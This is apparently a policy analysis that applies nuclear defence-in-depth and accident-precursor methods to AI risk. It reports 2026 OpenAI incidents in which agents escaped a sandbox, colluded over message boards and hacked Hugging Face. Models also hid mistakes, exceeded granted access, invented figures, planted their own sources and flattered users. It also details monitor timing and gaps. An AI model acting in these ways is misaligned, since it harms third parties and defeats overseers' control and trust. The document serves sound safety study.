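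The rationalist approach has a serious weakness: unlisted hazards add nothing to the uncertainty that a PRA reports. A team that left out half the causes of an accident could still give a narrow range for the other half, and a regulator who used that range to decide how much protection to require would require too little. The committee partly allowed for this by suggesting a strict limit on calculated uncertainty, to leave room for some that analysts cannot calculate. But deciding how much room to leave is as hard as estimating the unlisted share.

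A structuralist requires the containment without first asking what might cause the accident, which is an advantage when nobody knows. However, the layers still reflect the accidents their designers had in mind. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that engineers missed some important accident sequences until they had probabilistic risk assessment. In one, high-pressure coolant bursts into a connected low-pressure system and can then escape outside the containment. The structuralist approach also has no natural stopping point, because one can always ask what happens if the next layer fails too.

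The committee's preliminary compromise was to be structuralist about the main lines of defence and rationalist about the details. Every reactor would need some balance between prevention and containment, while analysts would use the known weaknesses of the PRA to decide where else to add protection. For example, fire PRAs left out smoke damage to equipment, so a regulator might demand barriers against smoke. Analysts could name that omission, but for unlisted hazards, only the structuralist part of the compromise gives dependable protection.

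The NRC never settled on a formal test of how much defense-in-depth is enough. Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016) note in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* that the term has not always been defined consistently. That year the commissioners told their staff not to develop formal criteria for sufficiency. According to the NRC's record of comments, the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, objected that the list of "factors" in the staff's 2017 draft guidance could be too prescriptive.

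For AI, the compromise should lean further towards the structuralists. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission lists a lack of operating experience with new technology as one reason for defence in depth, and no AI developer has a full PRA whose uncertainty could determine how much protection is needed. An assessor can reasonably expect every developer of a highly capable model to be able to contain and halt it, whatever the calculated risk. The rationalists' questions about whether a measure is necessary and sufficient still help decide how elaborate those protections should be.

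### Equipment for an accident nobody has described

The flood at Fukushima disabled several layers of protection at once. According to the Nuclear Energy Agency's 2016 guidance booklet *Implementation of Defence in Depth at Nuclear Power Plants*, the accident raised questions about how effective defence in depth was and how regulators could improve it.

In March 2012 the NRC ordered American nuclear plants to prepare for an outside event that cut off all alternating-current power and normal access to cooling water at every reactor on a site at once. The order did not specify what that event would be. Plants bought portable pumps, generators, hoses and cables that workers could connect in different ways. Operators would first use installed equipment such as batteries, then the portable equipment on site, and finally equipment from elsewhere. The industry set up national depots in Memphis and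 Phoenix to deliver that outside equipment within 24 hours.

A portable pump can replace a cooling system lost to a flood, a fire or something nobody has thought of. But plant owners had to consider particular hazards, such as earthquakes, floods and high winds, when choosing where to store it. An unforeseen event could destroy the portable pump along with the plant's own pumps. Keeping pumps at a distant depot reduces this danger because one event is unlikely to strike both places.

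A hospital that uses the dose model could prepare similarly by keeping printed dosing tables and having its pharmacists practise with them. The pharmacists could then treat patients without the model, whether the reason was a faulty update, a cyberattack or a sudden loss of confidence in its advice. They would still need another way to judge when to stop trusting the model.

### Which AI protections depend on the risk list

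Most AI protections need some foresight, but the amount varies greatly. The table orders them roughly from least to most dependent on a risk list.

| Protection | How it can help with an unlisted hazard | What people still have to foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to halt the system | Stops the model's output whatever is wrong | How to cope without the model |
| Limits on access and connectivity | Prevent harm to systems the model cannot reach | Which permitted connections could do harm |
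| Delay before scaling up | Gives people time to notice problems and fix them | What evidence should end the delay |
| Staged release | Confines early harm to a few users | What to measure, and for how long |
| General monitoring of behaviour | May reveal something odd that no test looked for | What counts as odd |
| Filter for weapons requests | Helps only by accident | The category of misuse |

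Staged release offers limited protection against rare faults. Suppose a fault in the dose model appears on average once in every 1,000 months of hospital use. A trial in 20 hospitals for one month would have a 2 percent chance of revealing it. A trial in 200 hospitals for five months would have a 63 percent chance, provided somebody was measuring the right thing. If the supplier released the model to 4,000 hospitals at once, the fault would appear about four times in the first month.

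A protection that could work against any hazard still depends on the list of named hazards if only those hazards can trigger it. For example, a developer may be able to cut a model off from the internet within minutes, but staff may be allowed to do so only when the model crosses a threshold for biological weapons or cyberattack. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties its strongest safeguards to thresholds of this kind. An assessor should therefore record what each protection does, what triggers it, and who may use it for a reason that appears in no policy.

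### OpenAI's measures in November 2026

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several protections with more general triggers. The company introduced many of them after July 2026, when its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its own employees, and another before outsiders can use it.

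During the research stage, OpenAI trains each frontier model in a sandbox, an environment that limits what the model's programs may do. Virtual machines separate the work from the underlying computers, and network controls cut the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to escape. The separation can protect against a model that attacks other computers for a reason nobody predicted.

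OpenAI's method of halting models is also general. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that a central control can stop further output from research work within 35 seconds of a command. OpenAI built the control into the system that runs the models, so research teams do not have to build their own. In September, after a model in training used a network misconfiguration to reach the internet, the company halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days.

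The company relies less on isolation once employees or customers start using a model, because the model needs outside access to be useful. The company then depends more on the model's good behaviour, controls over the surrounding system and monitoring, all of which require people to judge what the model should be doing. The protections that need the least foresight are therefore strongest before release, but a hazard like the drug shortage can arise only afterwards.

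### Whether safety frameworks allow for unknown threats

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer (April 2025), argued that developers' published frameworks made almost no allowance for threats nobody yet understood. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of the dangers of advanced AI, published the essay as the three writers' view, not the institute's.

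One review of frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI compares AI development to crossing a minefield. A good plan would help people avoid the mines they can detect, get better at detecting mines, and avoid the mines they still cannot detect. The review found that most of the frameworks made some attempt to deal with detectable mines and a few also supported better detection, but plans for undetectable mines were "largely absent".

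Collman and colleagues' best example is from Anthropic's policy of March 2025. Anthropic promised to make a compelling case that no threat it had left untested posed a substantial risk, but it excluded highly persuasive AI from its commitments because nobody understood that threat well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that a poorly understood threat may still be large. They also object that none of the companies stated how much risk it would accept or planned to estimate the total risk, including the part from unknown causes.

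The evidence on OpenAI is out of date because it comes from a review of the company's December 2023 framework, which OpenAI replaced in April 2025. The Research Categories in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) help with detection, but OpenAI still required a risk to be "plausible" and "measurable" before tracking it, so the update did little about hazards nobody could detect.

The 2026 frameworks only partly address the criticism. OpenAI now estimates probabilities for three of the four risks in its governance framework, but not for any risk outside the list. Anthropic states that its policy is not comprehensive. This is more candid than promising that nothing important is missing, but the statement protects nobody by itself. Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, a company body had to approve a safety case before general release, but the case covered only the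 listed capabilities that the model had reached. The September 2025 version has more categories.

The criticism therefore remains largely right about the frameworks, but it is weaker when applied to OpenAI's practice. Training a model without internet access can protect against some hazards that nobody has identified, although OpenAI adopted this measure only after its agents had escaped. An assessor should ask whether the company's rewritten Preparedness Framework will make such measures binding, since a company can abandon a practice more quietly than a published commitment.

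Collman and colleagues also want developers to quantify the risk from unknown causes. Any estimate made honestly today would span a very wide range, but a developer can install a halt control before anyone agrees on the estimate. Their stronger point is that people who expect to have missed something should plan for that.

### Layers that assume the same accident

Adding layers of protection achieves little if their designers all imagined the same accident. In an example from Drouin and colleagues, a plant with a faulty fire barrier may post someone to watch for fires. This can work well for a fire that grows slowly, but it is useless against a high-energy electrical arc, which does its damage before anyone can react.

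If one accident in ten violates an assumption that every layer of protection depends on, all the layers fail together in at least one accident in ten. Adding another layer that depends on the same assumption does not lower that minimum. The same arithmetic applies to overseers who share a list.

Most of the layers OpenAI describes seem to address a model that does something it shouldn't, such as escaping, leaking secrets or bypassing a restriction. But the dose model uses only the connections the hospital gave it, follows its instructions and conceals nothing, and the pharmacists approve its advice. The reduced dose it learned during the shortage could therefore pass every layer.

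Shared tools can also make layers fail together. For nuclear plants with digital safety systems, NRC staff review an assessment of common-cause faults that could disable several layers, including the effects of any that the design does not prevent. OpenAI uses AI models to look for gaps in its containment and to review what other models do. If those models come from the same family, they may miss the same problems. For each layer, an assessor can list the accident its designers had in mind and the tools it depends on. If the entries are all much the same, the next layer should be designed for a different accident.

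### What a monitor can notice

According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI monitors its models in several steps. Probes check a model's internal activity for patterns, reviewer models examine its reasoning and tool use, and other AI agents can read the full transcript and decide whether a person should intervene.

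When OpenAI tested the system by replaying the records of the Hugging Face attack, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but the company already knew about the attack when it ran the test. The escape in September is better evidence because it was a live event. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. But by then, OpenAI was already watching for this kind of escape onto the internet.

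Monitors also depend on what a model writes down. OpenAI explains that a model is easier to monitor when it states its intention to cheat. A fairer test of monitors would have outsiders design several kinds of harmful behaviour and keep them secret from the monitors' builders. The proportion detected would still apply only to hazards that the outsiders could imagine, but those hazards would not come from the builders' own list.

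Tracking outcomes can reveal problems that monitoring behaviour misses. *Quantitative Risk Analysis Support to Decision-Making for New Systems* (Youngblood and Dezfuli, 2019) recommends measuring how well a whole function performs where practical, because following good procedures does not guarantee a reliable system. For the dose model, a hospital could track whether patients recover as expected and how much of the drug is in their blood. These measurements might reveal the low doses even if every transcript looked normal and nobody had thought of a drug shortage.

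### Safety margins without a unit

Engineers can measure a reactor's safety margin in physical units. In the usual analysis of a coolant leak, for example, NRC rules limit the metal tubes around the fuel to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit, about 1,200 degrees Celsius. A calculated peak of 1,000 degrees Celsius leaves a margin of about 200 degrees for errors in the calculation, whatever their cause.

AI developers have no agreed equivalent. A company could stop training when a model scored ten points below a danger threshold, but nobody knows how much protection ten points would provide against a hazard the test does not cover. Even for the tested hazard, Collman and colleagues point out that a result gives a lower bound on what the model can do. Someone may later elicit better performance from the model, so the real gap between its capability and the threshold may be smaller or may not exist.

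РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that on 30 November 2026 OpenAI called for limits on how far AI may surpass people, and for proof of adequate safeguards before each new threshold. To track progress, OpenAI is considering combining perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with other tests. This could give a regulator a common scale of capability, but it would not show how close a model was to causing harm. OpenAI acknowledges that measures of intelligence do not guarantee that people can control a system.

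Time is a better unit for some accidents. In the replayed attack, OpenAI's security team would have had more than 30 hours between the first alert and the breach. In September, detection and the start of human review took up to 18 minutes, and the halt command can take another 35 seconds. A comparable accident that did its damage within about 19 minutes could be over before anyone stopped it, even if the reviewer decided immediately. A developer can measure and shorten these delays, although it cannot know how quickly an unlisted hazard would cause harm. For slow hazards such as the drug shortage, most of the delay would come before the first alert.

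### What general caution costs

General protections also slow down work that would have been harmless. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of one type while it strengthened its safeguards. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, the company's vice president of research and safety, said people would have to wait "as long as it takes" for their work to meet the new requirements before proceeding. Waiting an extra year for a model may also harm a hospital's patients if the model would have prevented more dosing errors than it caused.

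A rough calculation helps to separate cheap precautions from expensive ones. Suppose the listed hazards have a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe that would cost $100 billion, and a general protection would halve the risk from unlisted hazards. Its expected value then depends on the unlisted share:

| Unlisted share, u | Expected saving per year from unlisted hazards |
|---|---|
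| 0 | $0 |
| 0.02 | about $1 million |
| 0.5 | $50 million |
| 0.8 | $200 million |

A protection that costs $500,000 a year is worth buying unless the unlisted share is very small. At $50 million, the decision would depend on that unknown share if the protection worked only against unlisted hazards, but a halt control also works against listed ones. If it halved the listed risk too, it would save another $50 million a year and pay for itself even if the unlisted share were zero. In practice it would probably save less, because other safeguards already cover some of the listed risk. The case for general protection therefore depends less on the unlisted share than the case for searching for new hazards does.

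The calculation leaves out the danger that a company that pauses alone will let less careful rivals set the pace of development. OpenAI proposes requiring every leading developer to prove its safeguards at the same thresholds, so that being careful doesn't put a company at a disadvantage. In September 2026, it also promised to argue for international standards on when development should slow or stop. Common rules would reduce the disadvantage only if they covered a careful company's main rivals, and they could protect the companies already in front if no others could afford to prove their safeguards.

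The Advisory Committee's complaint about arbitrary appeals to defence in depth also applies here. A regulator who can justify any delay by pointing to the unknown will sometimes block changes that would have made people safer. One remedy is for the regulator to state in advance what evidence would end each precaution. For the dose model, a regulator might limit a new version to 200 hospitals until it had completed 1,000 hospital-months of use, with patients' results no worse than before and at least one successful shutdown drill in each hospital. The supplier would then know what it had to do, and the regulator would need a new reason to extend the limit once those conditions were met, although meeting them would not prove that the model had no unlisted hazards.

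## Using AI incidents to find and repair gaps in the lists

Once people are using a system, its failures can reveal hazards that earlier searches missed. The most useful failures are precursors, events that did no great harm but would have been part of a serious accident if more had gone wrong. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the state of the cooling system and cut back the emergency water. The reactor was running at only 9 percent of full power, and the operators discovered the open valve after about 20 minutes, so the core was not damaged. An engineer at the company that built the reactor warned colleagues that the same mistake at full power could damage the fuel, but the warning did not reach other plants. Eighteen months later, operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake at nearly full power, in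 a reactor built by the same company.

The 1977 event had exposed a gap in the risk models of the time, which mostly left out operators doing the wrong thing. Nobody had the job of comparing such events with the models.

### How the NRC selects and measures precursors

In 1978, Lewis and colleagues recommended that analysts study precursors as they appeared. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, and issued the programme's first major report in 1982.

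The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains how an event gets into the programme. Plant owners must report certain kinds of event to the NRC, and staff at Idaho National Laboratory review 100 to 200 of these reports a year. They keep a report if it meets at least one of five criteria:

- the reactor shut down unexpectedly and something else went wrong;
- the event was of a kind that can start a core-damage accident, such as a loss of outside electricity;
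- a safety system failed;
- the owner's own risk assessment gave the event a high enough score;
- the reviewer, from experience, thinks the event could have led to core damage.

About 85 percent of the reports get no further review. An NRC analyst reviews the rest and can dismiss some with a short pessimistic calculation. For the others, the analyst changes a computer model of the plant to match the event, treating what happened as certain and assigning probabilities to everything else. The result is the conditional probability of core damage.

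The small reactor in the NRC training course, with its tank and three pumps, shows how this works. In an ordinary transient, the chance that both safety systems fail is 0.00021. If a transient occurs while pump 3 is broken, the second system is useless, and the first fails if the tank, pump 1 or pump 2 fails. The conditional probability that both systems fail is then about 0.02, nearly a hundred times higher. If pump 3 was broken for a month and no transient occurred, the analyst calculates how much the fault raised the chance of core damage during that month. With ten transients a year, the increase is about 0.016.

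An event usually counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million. (At some plants the NRC sets a higher threshold for shutdowns, so routine ones do not qualify.) If the result is at least one in 1,000, the event is a "significant precursor", which the NRC reports to Congress. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* reports that analysts evaluated 63,005 events and conditions from 1969 to 2005. Of these, 262 exceeded one in a million, 26 exceeded one in 1,000, and three, including the Browns Ferry fire, exceeded one in ten.

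The latest significant precursor in the NRC's list was also at Davis-Besse. In 2002, workers found that leaking acid had eaten a deep cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Risk models already had event trees for a leak of the size that a hole there would cause, but analysts had estimated the frequency of such leaks largely from records of broken pipes, which contain no information about corroded lids. Debris could also have clogged the plant's emergency sump, and pumps might then have failed. NRC analysts assessed all these faults together and put the conditional probability at 0.006. The NRC's separate process for grading inspection findings normally considers one deficiency at a time, so it could have understated their combined risk.

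### What the precursor programme cannot catch

The programme's main weakness is that its analysts measure events with the same models whose completeness is in doubt. If an event belongs to an accident path that the model lacks, the calculation can understate the risk. The NRC partly guards against this by letting reviewers use their own judgment to select events, and by having analysts compare each event with the model and change the model where it doesn't fit. But the gaps can last a long time. The NRC did not finish adding earthquakes to its models of all the plants until December 2017, and added high winds in 2020. Most of the models still lack fires and floods inside the plant, so analysts estimate those separately.

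Some events never reach the analysts. Plant owners do not usually have to report the failure of one of several duplicate safeguards, although inspectors may mention it, and the programme excludes security events. Most of the events that analysts do see are of a familiar kind. For example, the NRC's results for 2024 list emergency diesel generator faults at Susquehanna, North Anna and FitzPatrick, and loss of electricity is already at the top of many plants' lists of risks.

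### A procedure for AI incidents

Nobody has a model of an AI system from which to calculate a conditional probability of catastrophe. An assessor can still write down what happened, what else would have had to go wrong for a disaster to follow, and what prevented it. The description should come before anyone looks at the risk lists, for the same reason that search teams should work without them. The assessor can then ask five questions:

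1. Was the hazard on any overseer's list at the time, or in any academic catalogue?
2. If it was on a list, had the overseer underrated it?
3. Did the list apply at that stage of development?
4. Who noticed first, and how long did it take for someone to act?
5. Which lists changed afterwards, and did the changes repair the gap?

The answers to the first three questions determine the repair.

| Finding | Label | Repair |
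|---|---|---|
| Nobody had recognised the hazard | Unlisted | Add it, and search for similar hazards |
| Somebody had recognised it, but the list left it out | Omitted | Add it, or show that it is too small to matter |
| The list included it, with too low an estimate or too weak a test | Underrated | Improve the test and revise the estimate |
| The list included it, but no check applied at that stage | Stage gap | Extend the check to that stage |

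An incident can have more than one label, because different links in the chain may have failed for different reasons. The assessor should use only documents that existed before the incident, to limit hindsight bias.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed bad ideas, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. On 2 May, it explained that it had combined several changes in training, including a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update.

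Sycophancy was an omitted hazard. Researchers had written about it for years, and avoiding it was part of OpenAI's public guidelines for its models, but no category in the Preparedness Framework covered it. (OpenAI had removed persuasion from that framework ten days before the update.) There was no stage gap, because the model went through the normal checks for release. The expert testers noticed the problem before any customer did, but they had only an impression, and the numbers were favourable.

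Afterwards OpenAI added sycophancy to its release tests and promised to block a launch over behaviour problems even if the metrics were good. In October 2025 it added users' emotional reliance on the model to its standard tests. These changes repair this gap, but they are separate from the framework for catastrophic risks. The "harmful manipulation" category that OpenAI adopted in 2026 might not cover the case either, because its definition refers to a "strategic distortion" of behaviour and nobody had planned the sycophancy.

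The harm from the update fell far short of a catastrophe, so an assessor could reasonably leave it off a list of catastrophic risks. The update is more useful as a precursor of a worse failure. OpenAI sent one faulty version to hundreds of millions of people at once. It withdrew that version quickly because the flattery was obvious, but a subtler fault that users liked could have lasted for months.

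### The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, in a sandbox meant to keep them off the internet. The agents got out, communicated through an unauthorised channel, and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release, and says the agents were mainly trying to cheat on the test by finding its solutions.

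Cyberattack had been on OpenAI's list since 2023, but there is good evidence that the company underrated the hazard. Its monitoring was not running on the model that escaped, and Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, attributed this to the company underestimating what the model could do.

The evidence of a stage gap is equally good. OpenAI did not intend to release this model and had not rated it Critical, so the Preparedness Framework did not yet require safeguards for it. OpenAI had also switched off some of its usual protections to measure the models' full ability. Its monitors covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not these tests. The missing protections mattered, as OpenAI later found that giving the models ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

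Underrating the model and leaving it unprotected during the test were closely connected. Under the framework, a high rating triggers the safeguards, but a company has to test the model to find its rating, so it runs the test under whatever safeguards it thought necessary beforehand. If the company guesses too low, the model's first opportunity to do harm comes during the test meant to reveal the danger.

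The case also involved harmful interaction among AI systems, a hazard that was in the MIT repository but had no category in any of the six overseers' documents compared earlier. Agents that OpenAI had set to work on separate tasks shared discoveries, divided up the work and adopted one another's goals. One agent stopped because it doubted that an action was authorised, then went ahead after another agent told it to. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board. An agent working alone might have been just as persistent, but it could not have used the others' discoveries.

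OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives a detailed record of who noticed what:

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet | The leaders who later handled the July alert did not know what this meant |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual activity, and responders traced it to a test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
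| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service | OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in | OpenAI had not yet connected it with its own agents |
| 19–20 July | An alert led OpenAI to investigate | OpenAI identified its agents' role and told Hugging Face |

OpenAI therefore had three precursors in about the six weeks before the break-in. Its staff saw each one and repaired some of the damage, but nobody assessed the three events together the way NRC analysts assessed the faults at Davis-Besse. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise concludes from the technical report that the company missed several warnings.

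The outside investigation is little help in understanding the missed warnings in May and June. METR and Redwood Research, another research firm, published a 91-page analysis of how the agents had worked together, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of the earlier warnings therefore comes from OpenAI, which missed them. It is candid, but an assessor should want somebody else to check it.

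OpenAI has since closed much of the stage gap by requiring monitoring of all training and testing in which its stronger models use tools. It also improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident, which helps explain how well they did when it replayed the attack.

### The behaviours OpenAI disclosed in September 2026

On 16 September, OpenAI published six reports of unexpected behaviour alongside *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The table uses the descriptions in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* and shows how far OpenAI's risk lists covered each behaviour.

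| Behaviour | Nearest hazard in the earlier comparison | Coverage in OpenAI's lists |
|---|---|---|
| An unreleased model rewrote its working summaries so as to disregard its normal constraints | Loss of human control | Part |
| GPT-5.6 Sol altered its summaries during training to hide mistakes | Loss of human control | Part |
| A model used access keys without permission, then invented the figures it could not find | Cyberattack, though far below the threshold | Full in name only |
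| A model put a file online so that it could cite the file as a source | None | None |
| Models used a software repository as a message board | Interaction among AI systems | None |
| Agents told to use only local files shared files on a public website | Interaction among AI systems | None |

Most of these are omitted hazards, or early forms of hazards that OpenAI was still studying. The most interesting case is the model that created its own source. One such file does little harm, but if many models did the same, people would find it harder to check what AI systems tell them. Even this hazard is listed, since the MIT repository has a subdomain for the pollution of information.

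OpenAI describes the cases as observed in the previous six months, but NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* reports that the earliest was from October 2025. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* says that in this earliest case a model uploaded a file to cite it, and dates the agents' file sharing to April 2026. The file sharing came before the message board that led to the July break-in. If outsiders had known about the file sharing, they might have asked what else agents could do with a shared channel.

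Limited use inside the company can also reveal behaviour that tests miss. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi quotes a July statement from OpenAI that internal use of a long-running autonomous model had revealed behaviour its deployment evaluations "had not captured".

The six did not include the episode that prompted the new reporting framework. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki for software developers and used it to exchange messages. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They made the episode public in September. Nolan (2026) notes in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the episode closely paralleled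 the events of July.

OpenAI had known about the wiki but had not disclosed it. According to NDTV, the company told reporters that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already described. Both reasons are understandable, and together they show how a precursor can go undisclosed when it fits no category that requires a report and staff see it as something familiar. An assessor should therefore ask to see incidents that a company decided not to report, including those it regarded as repeats.

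Under OpenAI's new framework, any employee can flag an incident, and safety and alignment staff decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks, in which OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, with no deadline for complex ones. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face break-in would have gone on the track with no deadline. The incidents that outsiders most need to hear about could therefore take longest to appear. OpenAI also warns that its reports do not show how often misalignment occurs. Because the company chooses which cases to publish, nobody can use these cases for a Good-Turing estimate of how many kinds of incident remain unseen.

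### What has changed in the lists since August 2026

When OpenAI decided in August to rewrite its Preparedness Framework, it said in a statement quoted by thezvi that it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing one. It does not appear to have published the replacement by the end of November. On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run of the kind that had produced the July agents. It added that it was "working on a framework to codify these practices".

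Meanwhile, OpenAI has kept using its existing ratings. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that on 5 November the company rated another model Critical under its safety framework. According to OpenAI's November account of how it manages risk, its Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee its decisions about whether a model's protections are sufficient at each stage.

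These changes mainly repair the stage gap, because OpenAI now applies more checks, and applies them earlier, to hazards it had already recognised. Neither the September guidelines nor the November account adds a risk category for harmful interaction among AI systems, although OpenAI trains its models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents and tests whether isolated agents can communicate. An assessor who reads the rewritten framework should first check whether it includes that category.

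It is too early to say whether other overseers have learned from the break-in, because every other list in the earlier comparison was written before it, including Anthropic's of 8 July. An assessor should ask each body for a later version or, if there is none, for its reasons. California has sued OpenAI, alleging that the break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro, and the company has signed agreements with four outside evaluators. Neither response adds a hazard to any list, though the evaluators' findings could eventually lead to an addition.

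### Whether the law requires a report of an event outside every category

California's SB 53 requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Legislators defined four kinds of incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and death or injury results;
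- a catastrophic risk, as the statute defines it, causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows much the same approach but gives developers 72 hours.

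The EU's AI Act instead defines a serious incident by its harm, so the cause does not have to appear on any list. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The EU Code gives developers two to 15 days to make a first report, depending on the harm.

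The difference matters for the hospital model that learned a reduced dose during a drug shortage. Suppose the low dose kills 60 patients. This would count as a serious incident in Europe, but it would probably fall outside California's definition unless officials read "loss of control" very broadly, because the case involves no weapon, cyberattack, deception or theft, and pharmacists approved every dose.

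| Event | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code | OpenAI's voluntary framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 deaths from the learned low dose | Probably not | Yes, once the developer sees a likely link | Probably not |
| A repeat of the GPT-4o update, with no known injury | No | No | Probably |
| A repeat of the Hugging Face break-in | Arguable | Probably | Yes |
| The six behaviours from September | Mostly not | No | Yes |

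(The table assumes that each law applies to the model in question, which is less certain for one that exists only inside a laboratory.)

California's deception clause is the most relevant to the break-in. The agents evaded OpenAI's controls, but lawyers could argue over whether they deceived the company and whether a hacking test was "designed to elicit" that behaviour. The European definition depends less on such questions, but it usually applies only after somebody has suffered serious harm. The Code mentions near misses as a possible reason for a developer to reassess its framework, but doesn't require the developer to report each one.

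OpenAI's voluntary framework covers near misses better than either law. It would still probably not cover the low dose, because the company defines misalignment as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints, and the dose model would have learned exactly what its supplier asked it to learn. Legislators could fill much of this gap by copying the NRC's open-ended criterion, so that developers would have to report any event that an experienced reviewer thought could have been part of a catastrophe, whatever its cause. Reviewers would disagree about borderline cases, but a short confidential report would take little time to write, and the receiving agency could drop most reports at the first screening, as the NRC does.

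### When the first incident is the catastrophe

Learning from incidents fails if the first incident is the disaster. Nobody could learn in time from an accident that ended civilisation, the way rocket engineers could learn from losing rockets. This objection holds for any hazard whose first visible effect is a catastrophe. For other hazards, the conditional probability used in the precursor programme helps to measure how much the objection matters.

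Let p be the chance that an event of a certain kind turns into a catastrophe. The chance that the first such event does so is also p. If it does not, overseers recognise the event and repair the gap with probability f, and otherwise they wait for the next one. The chance that a catastrophe comes before the repair is then

p/(p + (1−p)·f)

| Chance that an event becomes a catastrophe (p) | Every precursor leads to a repair (f = 1) | Half do (f = 0.5) | One in ten does (f = 0.1) |
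|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 2% | 9% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 18% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 67% | 91% |

The calculation assumes that events of this kind continue until one of the two outcomes occurs, and that p and f stay constant. When p is small, precursors are plentiful and the outcome depends mostly on whether anyone acts on them. OpenAI saw three precursors before the Hugging Face break-in and repaired too little after each. Three related events are a poor basis for estimating f, but they give no reason to think f was high. When p is large, even perfect investigations would come too late to prevent much of the risk, and only protections already in place can reduce that part. A halt control or a limit on connections lowers p, which also makes overseers more likely to get a chance to learn from precursors.

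The clear precursors to Three Mile Island, Challenger and Columbia are biased evidence for the optimist's view, because investigators search hard for warnings after a disaster. The evidence also comes from machines that changed little between events. With AI, p can rise each time a developer releases a more capable model or connects it to more systems, so a series of harmless incidents with one model gives limited reassurance about its successor.

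The objection is most serious for a model that hides its aims until it can succeed. Such a model might produce no visible precursor, and p for the first visible event could be close to one. But earlier, weaker models may try to hide their aims and do it badly. Two of the behaviours from September, in which models altered their own summaries to escape constraints or hide mistakes, could be early examples. Such behaviours are useful as warnings only if developers look for them in models still too weak to do much harm.

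Slow hazards are the opposite case. Each month that the dose model recommends too little of a drug, precursors occur in thousands of hospitals, and each has a tiny chance of becoming a catastrophe. Almost all the danger comes from f, because every patient's poor recovery has an ordinary explanation and nobody has a reason to connect the cases.
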